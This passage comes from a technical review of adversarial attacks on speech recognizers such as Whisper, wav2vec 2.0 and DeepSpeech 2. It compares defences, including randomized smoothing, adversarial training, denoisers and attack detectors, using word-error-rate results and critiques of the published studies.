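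| MP3 compression | 9% | 59% | 79% | 16 dB |
| Noise in training only | 13% | 46% | 83% | 15 dB |
| Noise at recognition only | 72% | 79% | 87% | 10 dB |
| Noise in both | 19% | 35% | 64% | 8 dB |
| Noise in both, with voting | 14% | 34% | 60% | 8 dB |

Adding noise only at recognition time ruins the transcripts, because the network has not learned to handle it. When noise is also added in training, smoothing clearly beats noisy training alone. Against Olivier and Raj's best defence, targeted attacks now need clearly audible noise, but an untargeted perturbation at 35 dB still makes the recognizer get a third of the words wrong. Their description of the defence as robust to all attacks with inaudible noise is therefore fair only for targeted attacks.

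Whisper seems ideal for smoothing because it already tolerates white noise well. In their later paper, Olivier and Raj tried smoothing on the multilingual Whisper base model without retraining it.

| Added noise | No attack | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| σ = 0.02 | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| σ = 0.03 | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

Smoothing prevented more than half of the errors under attack but nearly tripled the WER on clean speech. The louder noise made every result worse, so the defender can't get more protection simply by increasing the noise. Olivier and Raj do not mention adapting this attack to the smoothing, as they had done with DeepSpeech 2, so an attacker who averaged over the noise might be more successful than this attack was.

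### Training on attacks

Adversarial training confronts the network with the problem directly. At each training step, the defender computes a perturbation that raises the network's current loss, adds it to the recording, and trains the network to produce the correct transcript anyway. The defender thus looks for weights that

minimize the average over recordings of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

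To first order, the inner maximum grows with the size of the gradient, so adversarial training penalizes the steep gradients that an attacker relies on. It takes a lot of computation because every training step requires a multi-step attack.

*TransferBreaker* adapts this method to privately fine-tuned copies of public recognizers. An attacker will probably compute perturbations on the public model, so the simplest version trains the private network on those perturbations. For about half of the training examples, the complete version instead computes the perturbation from a mixture of the public and private networks' gradients, starting with mostly the public one and ending with equal shares. It also penalizes the distance between the private encoder's vectors for the attacked recording and the public encoder's vectors for the clean one.

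Averaged over four recognizers and three languages, the WER under perturbations from the public model fell from 92.6% to 42.8% with standard adversarial training and to 27.8% with TransferBreaker. On clean speech, the WER was 16.4% with ordinary fine-tuning, 20.3% with standard adversarial training and 18.9% with TransferBreaker.

The 27.8% figure applies to an attacker who has only the public model. The next table averages the published results for Whisper medium and wav2vec 2.0 in Polish and Portuguese, for which the team also tested better-informed attackers. All attacks are at 27 dB.

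| What the attacker has | Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard adversarial training | TransferBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 13.5% | 18.2% | 17.0% |
| The public model | 91.6% | 40.6% | 25.9% |
| A copy with the same defence, trained on other recordings | – | – | 44.6% |
| A copy with the same defence, trained on the same recordings | – | – | 49.1% |
| The private network itself | – | 57.6% | 57.8% |

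An attacker who knows the training recipe and applies it to other public recordings regains more than half of the effectiveness that the defence removes, relative to an attacker with full access. Against an attacker with full access, TransferBreaker does no better than standard adversarial training. Both still do far better than ordinary fine-tuning, which has a WER of over 90% even under the much weaker attack from the public model.

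The team tried several other attacks computed on the public model, including PGD with 1,000 steps and methods designed to improve transfer, but these changed the WER by only a few points. The remaining errors under full access are therefore a bigger concern than the choice of attack, at least for untargeted attacks, the only kind the team tested. Training with TransferBreaker was also slow. On one graphics card, training Whisper medium for one pass through 30 hours of speech took 0.4 hours with ordinary fine-tuning, 2.9 hours with standard adversarial training and 5.2 hours with TransferBreaker.

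In this experiment, the team also tested carry-over in the other direction, from attacks to ordinary noise. They added babble at 15 dB to the Polish recordings and, separately, compressed them with a codec for mobile phone calls.

| Recognizer | Training | Clean | Babble, 15 dB | Phone codec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | Ordinary | 9.6% | 12.9% | 17.8% |
| | TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 13.2% | 15.6% |
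| wav2vec 2.0 | Ordinary | 12.2% | 22.6% | 29.1% |
| | TransferBreaker | 16.8% | 20.7% | 25.1% |
| MMS | Ordinary | 8.9% | 15.6% | 20.1% |
| | TransferBreaker | 10.7% | 14.1% | 17.2% |

TransferBreaker lowered WER by 2 to 4 points on the compressed recordings, even though the codec was not part of the training. In babble, it lowered WER for two of the three recognizers by less than 2 points. It raised WER on clean speech by about as much, so it would be a poor way to prepare a recognizer for noise alone. Comparing it with training on noisy speech, using the same amount of compute, would show whether training on attacks improves robustness to noise in any way that training on noise does not.

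### Cleaning the audio before recognition

Engineers have long used speech enhancement programs to try to remove noise from recordings before passing them to a recognizer. These programs can help a recognizer that copes badly with noise. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02, a classical filter that estimates the SNR and suppresses the noise reduced the WER of Olivier and Raj's DeepSpeech 2 from 63% to 33%, and a Transformer recognizer's from 35% to 19%. But after Olivier and Raj trained DeepSpeech 2 on such noise, its WER was 16% without the filter and 18% with it.

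Large current recognizers resemble the trained DeepSpeech 2 in this respect. *When De-noising Hurts* reports that enhancement made recognition of noisy medical speech worse. Gemini in Gaussian noise was the most extreme case, with the semantic variant of WER rising from 11% to 58% after enhancement. Other types of noise showed smaller but consistent harm.

Two explanations are plausible. A recognizer trained on varied recordings may already separate speech from noise internally, and enhancement may remove faint details that it uses. Enhancement also adds artifacts, such as smeared frequencies and abrupt breaks, which people may not notice but which are rare in the recognizer's training data. The DeepSpeech 2 result fits the first explanation. Olivier and Raj had retrained that network on filtered audio, which should have reduced any trouble with unfamiliar artifacts.

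*When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) examines the same question for SAM-Audio, a large general-purpose model for separating sounds. It compares Whisper's transcripts of noisy Bengali and English speech with and without separation and, as the title indicates, finds that separation can make them worse. Audio that sounds better is therefore not necessarily easier for Whisper to transcribe. Separating voices is still useful when several people talk at once, and nearly all the systems for the dinner party recordings did it.

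A denoiser might work better against attacks, since an adversarial perturbation is also added noise. *TransferBreaker* tested two programs that process the audio before it reaches a Whisper medium model fine-tuned in the ordinary way. One is CleanUNet, a standard denoiser. The other uses diffusion, in which a network removes noise in many small steps. The attacker computed the perturbations on the public model without taking either program into account.

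| Defence | Polish, clean | Polish, attack | Portuguese, clean | Portuguese, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 86.7% | 12.5% | 83.6% |
| CleanUNet | 10.9% | 64.2% | 14.2% | 62.5% |
| Diffusion | 23.1% | 51.8% | 29.4% | 54.4% |
| TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 24.2% | 15.1% | 21.7% |

Even when the attacker did not account for the denoisers, more than half the words came out wrong. Diffusion removed more of the attack than CleanUNet but more than doubled the word error rate on clean speech.

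Żelasko and colleagues used a vocoder, a network that builds a new waveform from a spectrogram, so that the details of the original waveform did not reach the recognizer. With a DeepSpeech 2 trained on Gaussian noise, this reduced the WER under a targeted attack from 97% to 37%. When the attacker also computed gradients through the vocoder, the WER rose to 98%, but the attack still did not produce the attacker's chosen sentence (the WER measured against that sentence was 93%).

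Simple filters have the same weakness. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021), in *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, removed frequencies above about 7 kHz from spoken digits before a small recognizer of the older design transcribed them. The WER against the attacker's digits rose from 10% to 44%, while the WER on clean speech hardly changed. Adding a step that extracted only the slowest changes in the signal raised the WER against the attacker's digits to 94% but nearly tripled the WER on clean speech.

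A recognizer can have a high WER against the attacker's target and still write the wrong words. In one example from Pizarro and colleagues, the speaker said "five seven", the attack produced "eight six five", and the filtered recording gave "five five". The attacker also did not account for the filter, and they left adaptive attacks to later work. In the Dompteur experiments, an attacker who knew that the recognizer used a narrower frequency band moved the perturbation into that band.

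Yang and colleagues found almost no benefit from simple filters in their black-box tests. Averaging neighbouring samples raised the evolutionary attack's failure rate from 7% to 11%, and halving the sampling rate raised it to 10%. Neither filter made any difference against the attack that estimates gradients. A learned enhancement network stopped 81% of the evolutionary attack's attempts and 91% of the gradient-estimating attack's.

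However, an enhancement network gives the attacker another network to attack. Schwarzer and colleagues attacked four recent denoisers by using gradients to lower STOI, a formula that estimates how intelligible speech is. The attack could make all four turn intelligible speech into gibberish, even when the recording had almost no background noise. People could still understand the attacked recordings, but in the transcription test they got at least 46 percentage points fewer words right from the denoisers' output than from those recordings.

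This is strong evidence that coping with ordinary noise does not automatically carry over to adversarial noise, because the whole purpose of these networks is to remove ordinary noise. Full-SubNet+ resisted attack better than the others, but only because its gradients became too large for the computer to handle. Schwarzer and colleagues expect that a different method of searching for adversarial noise would get around this.

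The attack took about an hour per recording, and perturbations computed on one denoiser did not work on another. Schwarzer and colleagues therefore suggest switching between denoisers at random. They also tried adding Gaussian noise as a defence, though only against an attack that was not adapted to it. The added noise helped only at levels that harmed the denoisers' normal performance.

### Detecting attacks

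A detector only has to flag recordings that should not be trusted, without recovering the correct words. The system can then refuse a flagged command or ask the speaker to repeat it.

Yang and colleagues built a detector by adding a layer to the recognizer that draws its weights, the numbers that multiply its inputs, from a learned distribution each time it runs. An ordinary layer's weights are fixed. Running the recognizer several times on the same recording therefore gives a range of outputs. The distribution of these outputs differs between attacked and normal recordings, and the detector measures the distance between the two distributions. Yang and colleagues compared the detector with an older method, temporal dependency, which checks whether the output for the whole recording agrees with the outputs for its separate segments.

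The researchers tested both detectors on 6,000 recordings. A third had Gaussian noise, and the rest had perturbations from their two black-box attacks. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked recording higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Recognizer | Detector | AUC | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN-T | Temporal dependency | 82.3% | 12.2% | 6.4% |
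| | Random weights | 90.1% | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Conformer | Temporal dependency | 83.4% | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| | Random weights | 92.3% | 5.2% | 2.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Temporal dependency | 80.1% | 14.3% | 8.2% |
| | Random weights | 91.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% |

The columns are inconsistent, although they seem to show that the new detector can tell attacked speech from noisy speech. If the detector for the RNN-T flags 6.2% of harmless recordings and misses 2.3% of attacked ones, it classifies both recordings correctly in 93.8% × 97.7%, or 91.6%, of random pairs of one harmless and one attacked recording. The attacked recording has the higher score in all of those pairs, so the AUC can't be as low as 90.1%. The figures for the other two recognizers conflict in the same way, but by a smaller amount.

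The percentages may instead be shares of all 6,000 recordings. In that case, if the recordings with Gaussian noise are the harmless ones, the detector wrongly flagged 16% to 19% of them, depending on the recognizer. That would be a serious problem for a device that people use in noisy places.

The choice of noise also made the test easier. The Gaussian noise hardly affected the transcripts, while the attacks caused many errors. A detector that responded only to signs of recognition errors would have separated the two groups well, without detecting anything specific to an attack. Yang and colleagues did not include a harder test, using babble or a competing talker loud enough to cause as many errors as the attack does. A detector that failed such a test could still warn that a transcript is unreliable, but it would mistake loud background speech for an attack.

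Yang and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the detector and optimized the perturbations against both it and the recognizer. The detector still stopped 92% of attempts at "open the door" with the evolutionary attack and 94% with the other attack. But this attacker had only black-box access. A white-box attacker could average gradients over many draws of the random weights, much as Olivier and Raj did with random noise, and nobody has shown that the detector would withstand this.

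False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If one recording in a thousand contains an attack and a detector wrongly flags 5% of the others, it raises about 50 false alarms for each attack.

A simpler detector could run the recognizer in two number formats and compare the transcripts, since changing the format often disrupts the sentence a targeted attack is meant to produce. An attacker who knows about the check can get around it by computing the perturbation for several formats at once.
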